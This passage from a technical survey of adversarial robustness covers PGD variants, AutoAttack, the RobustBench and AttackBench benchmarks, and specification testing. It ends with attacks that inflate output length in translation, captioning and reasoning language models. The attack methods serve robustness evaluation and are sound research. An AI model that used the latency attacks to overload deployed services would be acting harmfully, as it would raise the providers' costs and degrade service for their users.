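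The sixth indicator also gave warnings for six classifiers that researchers considered robust. Two automatic versions of PGD failed on at least two of ten images for each classifier, even with no limit on the perturbation. The attacks were therefore imperfect, and the true accuracies may be lower than the reported ones, but these failures do not show by how much. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of warnings does not prove anything about the model, because the indicators cover only known kinds of failure.

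The third indicator revealed a fault in four widely used attack libraries. Their PGD code returned the last point of a run even when an earlier point had succeeded. Fixing this takes a few lines of code, but the libraries that Doldo and colleagues examined in 2025 still did not check for success during a run.

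## Stronger variants and how they compare, 2017 to 2026

Most successors to PGD keep its loop of gradient step and projection but change one part of it: the step direction, the loss, the step size or the goal of the search.

### Momentum

In 2017, Dong and colleagues added momentum to the basic iterative method. Their attack keeps a running total v of past gradients and steps along the total instead of the latest gradient g:

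v = μ · (previous v) + g / ‖g‖₁

next x = projection of x + α · sign(v)

Dividing each gradient g by ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g, gives every gradient the same size when it is added to the total. The number μ sets how much of the old total carries over.

Dong and colleagues designed the momentum attack to produce adversarial examples that transfer between models. A substitute model's gradient changes from point to point, partly because of quirks that the real target does not share. The attack keeps a running total of these gradients, which gives more weight to directions that persist over many points, and the target is more likely to share those directions.

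Momentum can also get an attack out of a cycle. In the two-input example with c = 0.9, sign steps of 0.25 from (0, 0) never leave the diagonal, because taking the sign discards the difference in size between the gradient's two entries. Momentum's running total keeps that difference, and with μ = 1 its two entries have opposite signs at the fifth step, so the run leaves the diagonal. It overshoots to the corner at (1, −1), turns back, and reaches the violation at (1, 0) on the 17th step.

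Momentum appears to help even when the attacker has the target's own gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. For each of three loss functions, the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often left the lowest accuracy of the six.

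### One run per target class

An attack that lowers the margin tries to raise the logit of whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the current point. That class may be unable to overtake the correct one anywhere in the perturbation set, while another class could.

Suppose the perturbation is a single number d between −1 and 1. The correct class's logit is always 0, class A's is −0.3 + 0.2d, and class B's is −0.6 − 0.7d. An untargeted attack that starts at d = 0 raises d, because A is the closest rival there. It fails because A's logit is still only −0.1 when d reaches 1. An attack that targets B lowers d instead and succeeds, because at d = −1 B's logit is 0.1, above the correct class's. With random starts and small steps, the untargeted attack succeeds only if it starts in the third of the range below d = −1/3, while the targeted attack succeeds from every start.

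Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019 running the attack once for each wrong class, each time raising that class's logit relative to the correct one. This takes nine runs on a dataset with ten classes, but 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein reduce the number of runs by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

One comparison used nine targeted runs and five untargeted runs from random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks. The largest difference was 12.5 percentage points, on a network with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack's extra runs may explain some of the smaller gains. On handwritten digits, it usually did slightly worse despite the extra runs.

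### The logit-ratio loss

Cross-entropy fails on networks with very large logits because its gradient rounds to zero, as it did on defensively distilled networks. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids the softmax, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing one difference of logits by another. They call the result the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

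DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly, and becomes positive once another class leads. Multiplying every logit by 10 multiplies both differences by 10, so the ratio stays the same. The table shows this for three classes, the first of which is correct.

| Logits | Cross-entropy gradient for the second logit | Margin | DLR |
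|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.117 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10) | 0.000000002 | 20 | −0.5 |
| (500, 300, 100) | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as zero | 200 | −0.5 |

All three networks make the same decisions, but the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero on the second and zero on the third. Scaling also changes the direction of this gradient. The third class has about 14% as much weight as the second class in the first row, and practically none in the second row. The ratio is the same function of the image for all three networks, so its gradient with respect to the image is also the same.

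Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 network where almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD on cross-entropy hardly worked, but it became much more effective when they divided the logits by a constant. Without rescaling, their improved version of PGD left accuracy at 79.67% with cross-entropy and 44.50% with the ratio. On another network, the figures were 89.48% and 0.49%.

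Besides scaling, the denominator favours points where one rival is close to the correct class and the third class is far behind, which steers the search towards a change of label. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not work for binary classifiers. A targeted version replaces the highest other logit with the target's logit, and the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

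### Auto-PGD and the step size

Plain PGD uses one step size throughout. Auto-PGD, also by Croce and Hein, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of steps.

The first step has size 2ε, enough for a pixel to cross its whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack then checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

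1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. With ε = 8/255, the step starts at 16 brightness levels. Eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level, small enough for the attack to settle near a local maximum.

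Auto-PGD also has a form of momentum, in which each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move. Unlike the method of Dong and colleagues, Auto-PGD under L∞ takes the sign of each gradient before combining anything. In the two-input example, PGD's cycle raises the loss on only half of its steps, so Auto-PGD would halve the step size. But from (0, 0), all its moves lie on the diagonal, which contains no violation when c = 0.9, so it would need another starting point to find one.

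On the 43 networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 35 with the ratio. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Average accuracies after the attacks show how much each change contributed:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
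| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average accuracy by more than four percentage points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The Carlini–Wagner loss and the ratio gave similar averages, but the Carlini–Wagner loss had worse failures. On one network it left accuracy 21 points higher than the ratio did, and it never beat the ratio by more than five points.

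The number of steps has to be set in advance because the checkpoints depend on it. A run planned for 1,000 steps explores for longer, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. Stopping it after 100 steps would therefore give a weaker attack than planning for 100.

### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed distance, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the shortest distance at which the label changes, as Szegedy and colleagues tried to do in 2013. For the three-pixel cat image, that distance is 0.107 in L2. A single search for it shows that the label is safe within any radius up to 0.107 and unsafe within any larger one. PGD at ε = 0.1 would find no adversarial example, and that result would not give the distance at which the label changes.

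The shortest distances across a test set give a curve of robust accuracy against ε, which shows whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or drops sharply just beyond the radius its designers chose. Like any robust accuracy measured with an attack, the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) adjusts the radius during the search. While the current point has the correct label, it enlarges the radius by a few per cent, and once the label changes, it shrinks the radius by the same percentage. At every step it moves along the gradient and rescales the perturbation to the current radius. On the cat image, with changes of 5%, the radius goes from 0.100 to 0.105 to 0.110, where the label changes, then back to 0.105, and it continues to oscillate around the true minimum.

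Another minimum-norm attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. This approximation is exact for a linear model. On the cat image, the first step is (−0.086, 0.057, −0.029), which brings the margin to zero. In a deep network the boundary curves, so the attack has to recalculate the approximation and step again.

Minimum-norm attacks return points on or just beyond the boundary. A randomised classifier may classify such a point correctly on its next run, so Croce and Hein did not use FAB on most of the randomised defences they tested.

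A fixed-radius attack can also find short distances if the user repeats it at different values of ε. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this with Auto-PGD and found that it competed well with attacks designed to minimize distance.

### AutoAttack

Each variant helps on some networks and fails on others, and designers of a defence may not know which attack their model needs. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a single test called AutoAttack:

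- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss, nine runs of 100 steps.
- The targeted version of FAB, nine runs of 100 steps.
- Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example for it. Two attacks that reduce a model to the same accuracy may succeed on different images, so the combination can be stronger than the best single attack.

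Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores show that it helped. Gradient masking can defeat the other three parts together because they all use the model's gradients, but it does not directly affect Square Attack's random search.

This made a difference on a network defended by k-winners-take-all, which makes the loss surface discontinuous. The network's accuracy on clean images was 79.28%. FAB found no adversarial examples, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the designers had reported.

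Square Attack was also the strongest of the component attacks on handwritten digits. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network to 88.56%, while each version of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. The thresholds in that network's first layer probably remove gradients that the other attacks need.

#### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the accuracy AutoAttack found was within 0.03 points of the figure from an evaluation that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

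The attacks were adapted for randomised defences, for example by averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

Adversarially trained networks lost less robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For one digit network, a proof also gave a lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so the true value was known to within 0.64 points.

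AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. It left the k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy under attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16% by estimating average slopes. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and current robust accuracies

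In 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare defences. It fixes the datasets, perturbation radii and attack so that differences in robust accuracy come from the models, not from how hard each designer tried to break their own model. It also distributes trained networks for others to test.

The leaderboard accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when classifying an image. These rules exclude many of the defences that had made earlier attacks unreliable. The organisers argue that a standard test can be accurate within these limits, whereas adaptive attacks take too much time and cannot be standardised. They still accept results from adaptive attacks, because designers may otherwise fit their defences to AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the project's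 paper, especially welcomes such results where there are signs that AutoAttack is overestimating robustness.

If another evaluation finds lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure. In late 2020, for example, it listed the best CIFAR-10 network at 65.87%, the accuracy reported in its designers' paper, rather than the 65.88% measured with AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers all 98 networks listed for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, none of them more recent than 2024. The best, a wide residual network trained with a method called MeanSparse, classifies 75.28% of the images correctly under attack. An adversary limited to changes that people hardly notice can therefore still make it misclassify about a quarter of these small photographs.

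On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, the 30 networks on the leaderboard average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Large recent networks do better. Doldo and colleagues measured 58.15% and 59.27% on two of them, though they used 1,000 steps of PGD, which is a weaker test than the leaderboard's full one.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unperturbed images. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. On unperturbed images, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate for CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate for ImageNet. About half of the comparisons across all datasets used a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one.

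### AttackBench

Papers that propose a new attack usually compare it with older ones, but the models, amounts of computation and software often differ. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, using code from six software libraries and from the attacks' original designers.

Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which allows about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and stored the best adversarial example found at any point, so an attack was not penalized if its final point was worse. Fixed-radius attacks had to search for the smallest successful ε within the same limit. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended and some robust.

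#### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the shortest distance that any of the attacks found. These distances describe the best attack known, and every individual attack receives a score according to how close it comes:

optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best known curve)

The curves plot robust accuracy against ε, up to the radius ε₀ at which the best known attack succeeds on every image. B is clean accuracy multiplied by ε₀, which is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds.

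Suppose a model labels two images correctly, and the shortest distances found for them are 0.02 and 0.06. The best known curve stays at 100% up to 0.02, then at 50% up to 0.06, so the area under it is 0.04. B is 0.06. An attack that needs 0.03 for the first image and 0.06 for the second has an area of 0.045, so its optimality is (0.06 − 0.045) / (0.06 − 0.04), or 75%. The final score is the average over all the networks tested.

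A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack found a closer adversarial example. All of them might have missed one.

#### Which attacks ranked best

| Distance | Best on CIFAR-10 | Score on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (number of changed values) | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | DDN |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD |

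σ-zero and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks, like DDN. Auto-PGD tied with DDN at 92.9% on CIFAR-10 under L2, and its untargeted version scored 97.5% under L∞, only 0.1 points behind the targeted one.

With equal computation and a search over ε, the newer attacks were only slightly better on average than the basic iterative method from 2016. The basic method scored 94.6% under L∞ on CIFAR-10, where FGSM scored 62.9%, and 98% on ImageNet, where targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.2%. Attacks with similar averages can still differ greatly on a single network with masked gradients, where a stronger loss or a random search helps most.

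Nearly all the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, so the step size doesn't depend on the gradient's size. All the top-ranked attacks vary the step size, but only a few use momentum or similar methods. This suggests that varying the step size matters more than adding momentum, although the attacks differ in other ways too.

#### Different programs for the same attack

Results could depend more on the software than on the choice of attack. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored about 26%. The library used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed computation before the attack could try smaller radii.

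On ImageNet under L∞, the original Auto-PGD program, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used the ratio loss, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors that made several attacks crash. If a paper reports "Auto-PGD" without naming the program and its settings, readers therefore can't tell how strong the attack was.

The benchmark mostly uses default settings, which favours attacks whose defaults suit the limit of 2,000 passes. The limit made the Carlini–Wagner attack's search much shorter than usual. The ranking might change with more computation.

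### Stopping when a point repeats

PGD tends to cycle, and Doldo and colleagues used this to save time. Their program records a short numerical fingerprint, or hash, of each perturbation and stops the run when a hash repeats.

Stopping an attack when it returns to an earlier point does not change the result. The model, loss and step size are fixed, so the same point gives the same gradient and leads to the same next point. If the attack found no adversarial example between the two visits, repeating those points will not produce one. This argument fails for an attack with momentum, whose next step also depends on earlier ones, and for a model that makes random choices.

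They tested 12 robust networks with a limit of 1,000 steps and a step of ε/4. Accuracy was identical with and without early stopping on every network. The reduction in steps varied widely:

| Dataset | Networks | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90 to 92% for four, 42% for one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 96%, 95% and 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 96% for two, under 2% for two |

In this comparison, both programs stop when they find an adversarial example. On a large ImageNet network, the median successful attack took three steps. The median unsuccessful attack repeated a point after 82 steps, whereas ordinary PGD would have continued to 1,000. On the two CIFAR-100 networks with little saving, most unsuccessful attacks did not repeat a point within the limit, and keeping the hashes slowed the tests by at most 2%.

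Two different perturbations can in principle have the same hash, which would stop a run too early, but the identical accuracies suggest this was not a problem in practice. A repeated point also gives no information about other starting points. Using the saved steps for random restarts on seven CIFAR networks lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

Doldo and colleagues also report that plain PGD reduced accuracy further than Auto-PGD did on five of these seven networks, but this result needs caution. On one network, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, whereas Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with a single run of 100 steps. The later test allowed more steps and should have found at least as many adversarial examples, so something in its set-up probably weakened Auto-PGD.

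In a comparison with the RobustBench leaderboard, PGD came within one percentage point of the listed figure for four of five ImageNet networks. It came within three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100. Plain PGD can therefore give a good estimate of robustness for many adversarially trained networks, but confirming this for a new network requires running a stronger attack.

### The path of an attack

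Robust accuracy records only whether an attack succeeded. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examined whether the path of a PGD run gives more information about a model's robustness. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, in three ways: on ordinary images, with PGD at ε = 0.1, and with PGD at ε = 0.2.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
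|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded one 20-step run from a random start for each of 3,000 correctly labelled images per network. He measured the loss at each step, the step at which the label first changed, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

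The average loss rose almost identically on the two adversarially trained networks, and the final values differed by only 0.052. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-percentage-point gap between their robust accuracies and concludes that loss curves are not a reliable measure of robustness. But he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by 2.3 points, while the 60-point gap is at ε = 0.2. The networks are about equally robust at ε = 0.1, so their similar curves there are not evidence against using loss curves.

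The gradient measurements support his conclusion better. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network's gradients were less consistent, yet it was slightly more robust at this radius and far more robust at the larger one. A smooth, steady path is therefore not in itself a sign of robustness.

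The step at which the label changed separated the networks most clearly. The ordinary network typically failed after the first step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the other two. The share of images that survive to the last step is the robust accuracy under that attack, and the step counts also show how quickly the remaining images fail. Durgule recommends using such measurements alongside robust accuracy. He tested only one small design on one dataset, so the exact values may not apply to larger networks.

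### Choosing a variant

The compute figures below are per image. They assume 100 steps per run unless the table gives another number, and they do not account for stopping after a success.

| Variant | What it changes | Gradient evaluations | When to use it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Direction of the step | 100 | To make examples on a substitute model, or to escape a cycle | Can overshoot, and rules out exact cycle detection |
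| One run per target | Loss | 100 per target class | When several wrong classes compete | Expensive with many classes |
| Logit-ratio loss | Loss | 100 | When large logits make cross-entropy useless | Needs at least three classes and a useful gradient |
| Auto-PGD | Step size | 100 | As a first strong attack without tuning | Can lose to large fixed steps when gradients are masked |
| Minimum-norm attacks | Goal of the search | About 1,000 in AttackBench | To measure robustness at many radii | Results near the boundary may fail on randomised models |
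| AutoAttack | Combines four attacks | 1,000 for Auto-PGD, plus 900 FAB steps and 5,000 queries without gradients | As the minimum test of a new defence | Not adapted to the defence |
| Cycle detection | When PGD stops | Up to 96% fewer than 1,000-step PGD | For long fixed-step runs on robust models | Saves little if points do not repeat |

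## From class labels to other specifications, 2018 to 2019

Most of the attacks described so far test a single requirement, that small changes to an image leave its label the same. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied the same kind of search to other requirements, such as a limit on the length of a translation. Kohli and colleagues set out the programme in March 2019, defining a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the system's specification. They described three ways to deal with bugs in trained models: search for them, train models to avoid them, and prove that there are none.

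### From a requirement to an attack

Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, wrote a specification as

F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S

Here F is a violation function, a number calculated from the model's input and output that is positive when the input breaks the requirement. Testing a model then takes five steps:

1. Choose the set S of allowed inputs and a way to project onto it.
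2. Write the violation function F.
3. If part of F has no useful gradient, replace that part with a surrogate loss.
4. Run PGD to make F, or its surrogate, as large as possible within S.
5. Run the model on the result and check it against the original requirement.

For label robustness, F is the negative of the margin. For the car controller that must brake within ten metres of an obstacle, F is the throttle output minus the brake output. If the throttle is at 0.25 and the brake at 0.30, F is −0.05, and PGD changes the sensor readings to raise F. The projection resets any distance reading above ten metres to ten.

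The fifth step is necessary because the surrogate's value can improve without the model breaking the requirement. A search can also fail because the surrogate's gradient leads away from the violations.

### Limits on output length

*Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to models that translate sentences or write captions. These models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit and feeds it back into the model for the next step. The process stops when a special end token is picked.

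Let ℓ(x) be the step at which the model first picks the end token. The specification is

ℓ(x) ≤ K for every x in S

An attacker could exploit a violation to overload an online translation service by sending inputs that produce very long outputs. A program that receives the output may also fail if it expects shorter text.

The length ℓ(x) is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. A tiny change to a pixel normally leaves every chosen token the same, and therefore also the length. Wang and colleagues replaced the length with a surrogate based on the logits. For an input whose output currently has k tokens, PGD minimises

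J(x) = sum over t = 1 to k of max( end-token logit at step t − highest other logit at step t, −ε )

The difference inside the brackets is positive when the model stops at step t and negative when it continues. The constant ε limits how much any one step can contribute. In the following example, the output ends at step 4 and ε is 1.

| Step | End-token logit minus highest other logit | Contribution to J |
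|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | −5.7 | −0.7 |

The limit makes the contributions from steps 1 and 2 constant, so the gradient comes only from steps 3 and 4. Without it, the attack could keep lowering the sum by reducing the end token's score at steps 1 and 2, where that token is already far behind. In this example J is already negative, but the output still ends at step 4. J guarantees a longer output only when it is below −3, because three steps can contribute −1 each while the end token still wins at the fourth. Otherwise, one has to run the decoder and count the tokens.

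The surrogate still has jumps that the gradient does not reflect. A small change to the input can alter an early token, and because the model receives that token at the next step, all the later logits may change at once.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

An attack cannot change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel's brightness. For translation, Wang and colleagues let S contain every sentence of the same length as the original that differs from it in at most a fraction δ of its tokens. With δ = 30%, the attack can replace up to three tokens of a ten-token sentence.

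To get a gradient, they replaced each token the attack may change with a probability distribution over the vocabulary and used PGD to adjust the probabilities. The attack must then sample tokens from these distributions in a way that lets gradients pass through the sampling step.

It starts from a method called the Gumbel-max trick, which *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out in two steps. For each token j with probability pⱼ, draw uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ). Then pick the token with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ. This picks each token with exactly its own probability, but picking the highest value has no useful gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, therefore used a softmax instead:

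weights = softmax( (log p + g) / τ )

The result is a mixture of tokens, and the temperature τ controls how closely it resembles a single one. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the random draws u are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3:

| Word | Probability | log p + g | Weight at τ = 10 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.0001 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.367 | 0.654 | 0.9999 |
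| tree | 0.2 | −1.80 | 0.298 | 0.081 | 0.0000 |

The model receives the weighted average of the words' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. At τ = 0.1 the average is almost exactly the embedding of "cat", but a slight increase in the score for "cat" changes its weight almost 200 times less than at τ = 1. A higher temperature gives a more useful gradient, but it makes the input less like a real word.

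Wang and colleagues gave the original token a starting score of 1 and every other token −1, then applied a softmax to get probabilities. Their translation model has 36,548 input tokens, so by this formula the original token starts with a probability of 0.02%. The search therefore begins with almost random words in the positions it may change. PGD can set the scores to any numbers, so it needs no projection. At the end, the attack draws real tokens from the final distribution, and the resulting sentence may not produce the long output that the mixture of tokens did.

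### Experiments on digits, photographs and translation

The first model was a small network that Wang and colleagues trained to list the digits in an image from left to right. Each image contained one to three handwritten digits, and the model never listed more than three digits for a training image. For each of 100 test images, Wang and colleagues tried 10,000 random perturbations and 10,000 steps of PGD at six L∞ radii, with pixel values between −1 and 1.

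Neither method lengthened any output at radii of 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. PGD succeeded at larger radii. At 0.25, for example, it changed an image of a single 3 so that the model listed "3, 3, 5, 3".

The second model, Show-and-Tell, writes captions for photographs and was trained on captions of at most 20 words. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 photographs at a radius of 0.5, a quarter of the full brightness range. PGD made the model write a 25-word caption for one photograph, and neither method produced a caption longer than 20 words for any of the other 499.

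The third model translates German into English. The test used 100 sentences whose translations had 75 tokens or fewer, and a translation counted as very long if it had more than 100. Random search replaced randomly chosen tokens with random ones 10,000 times per sentence, which made a million translations at each value of δ. PGD also chose the positions at random, but used 800 gradient steps to find the replacements.

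| Share of tokens changed | Random search: very long translations per million | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79 | Low success rate |
| 50% | 11 | Low success rate |
| 100% | 3 | 10% of attacks gave a very long translation |

Random search did better when it changed fewer tokens. Its longest output had 312 tokens, from a six-token input, while PGD found a three-token input with a 575-token output. The long translations often ended by repeating one or a few words, such as "names" dozens of times. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the decoder can get stuck in one state.

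They describe PGD's 10% success rate as 1,000 times that of random search, but this compares a whole attack of 800 steps with a single random try. PGD needed about 8,000 gradient steps for each very long translation. Random search needed about 333,000 translations when it changed every token, but only about 12,700 when it changed 30%. A gradient step also includes a backward pass, so random search at its best setting took roughly as much computation per success as PGD.

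To find out what limited PGD, Wang and colleagues let it replace the embeddings at the chosen positions with any numbers. Every attack then produced an output of more than 500 tokens. This shows that the surrogate worked well and that the difficulty was in finding real words. However, these outputs do not violate the original specification, because the altered embeddings do not correspond to any words a user could type.

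### A sound model or a weak search?

Only one of the 500 photographs led to a long caption. Show-and-Tell may be almost incapable of writing long captions, or the attack may have missed the images that cause them.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to two features of the model. One is a strong bias towards sentences like the training captions, which would make the model genuinely robust. The other is that its decoder uses sigmoid gates, functions that level off near 0 and 1. Where a gate has levelled off, its gradient almost vanishes (at an input of 10, a sigmoid's slope is only about 0.00005), so PGD could fail to find violations even if they exist.

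A proof would decide between the two explanations, so Wang and colleagues also built a verifier. It translates the model into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether it is active. At each decoding step, a similar variable for every token records whether the model picks it. The solver then searches S for the input that maximises

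minimum over t = 1 to K of ( highest other logit at step t − end-token logit at step t )

If the maximum is positive, another token outscores the end token at all K steps, and the input that achieves the maximum violates the specification. If the maximum is negative, then for every input in S the end token scores highest at some step, which proves the specification. The verifier uses the smallest difference rather than a sum, as J does, so the sign of the maximum determines exactly whether the specification holds.

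The researchers ran the verifier on the digit model with a limit of 30 minutes per image. At small radii, it proved that no perturbation could lengthen the output, so PGD had failed there because no violations existed. As the radius grew, the verifier ran out of time on more images. PGD found violations for some of these, but a large share remained undecided.

The proof did not cover Show-and-Tell, so nobody knows whether a longer caption is possible within the radius for the other 499 photographs. Wang and colleagues tested the verifier only on the digit model, and their translation handles linear operations and ReLUs but not sigmoid gates.

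### Later tests of output length

Output length has become more important with large language models, because each token they generate adds to the cost of running them. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks that make models slow or expensive to run. They use "worst case" only for a proven maximum, because most of the studies they cover find inputs that have this effect but don't prove that they are the worst possible.

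The obvious defence is to stop every output after K tokens. This guarantees the specification ℓ(x) ≤ K, but an output cut off before the answer may be useless. Gu and colleagues note that such limits reduce usefulness and fairness.

Later attacks also changed the surrogate. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested models that describe and answer questions about images. It criticises earlier attacks for suppressing the end token equally at every position, which wastes effort where the output was unlikely to end. The clipping in J already avoids some of this waste, because a step where the end token is far behind contributes no gradient. *LingoLoop Attack* concentrates on positions where an ending is likely and also steers the model into repetition. With the usual limits on output length relaxed, its inputs produced over 367 times as many tokens as ordinary inputs.

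In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different output each time. This makes a surrogate that sums over thousands of steps hard to optimise, because one unexpected token can change the rest of the output.

The attack's main surrogate is therefore the probability that the output begins with a short phrase expressing doubt. A model that starts this way tends to keep questioning its own reasoning, which lengthens the answer. Two further terms push the model to keep attending to that phrase and to stay uncertain about the next token. On school mathematics problems, the attack lengthened responses by up to 31.5 times.

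Miao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected length. For example, if the chance of stopping is at most 1% at every step and there is no length limit, the expected length is at least 100 tokens. But the theorem assumes such a bound for every unfinished output the model could reach after the phrase, and no search can check them all. The theorem helps explain why the surrogate works, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

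When a model samples its output randomly, the input no longer determines the output's length, so a specification has to limit the expected length or the probability of a long output. One long response shows that such a response is possible, but it doesn't by itself establish a violation.

### Energy in a learned pendulum model

Output length needed a surrogate, but many other requirements are already differentiable. Qin and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum with friction. The state consists of the horizontal position w, the height h and the angular velocity ω, and the network predicts the state a moment later. A pendulum of mass m and length l has the energy

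E(w, h, ω) = mgh + ½ml²ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction can only remove energy, so the violation function is the predicted energy minus the current energy:

F = E(w′, h′, ω′) − E(w, h, ω)

With g = 9.8, a one-kilogram pendulum one metre long, at a height of 0.20 metres and with an angular velocity of 1, has an energy of 1.96 + 0.50 = 2.46 joules. If the network predicts a height of 0.21 metres, it can predict an angular velocity of at most 0.897 without increasing the energy. A prediction of 0.92 gives an energy of 2.481 joules, so F is 0.021 and the specification is false. A prediction can therefore violate a physical law even if its error looks negligible in an ordinary accuracy test.

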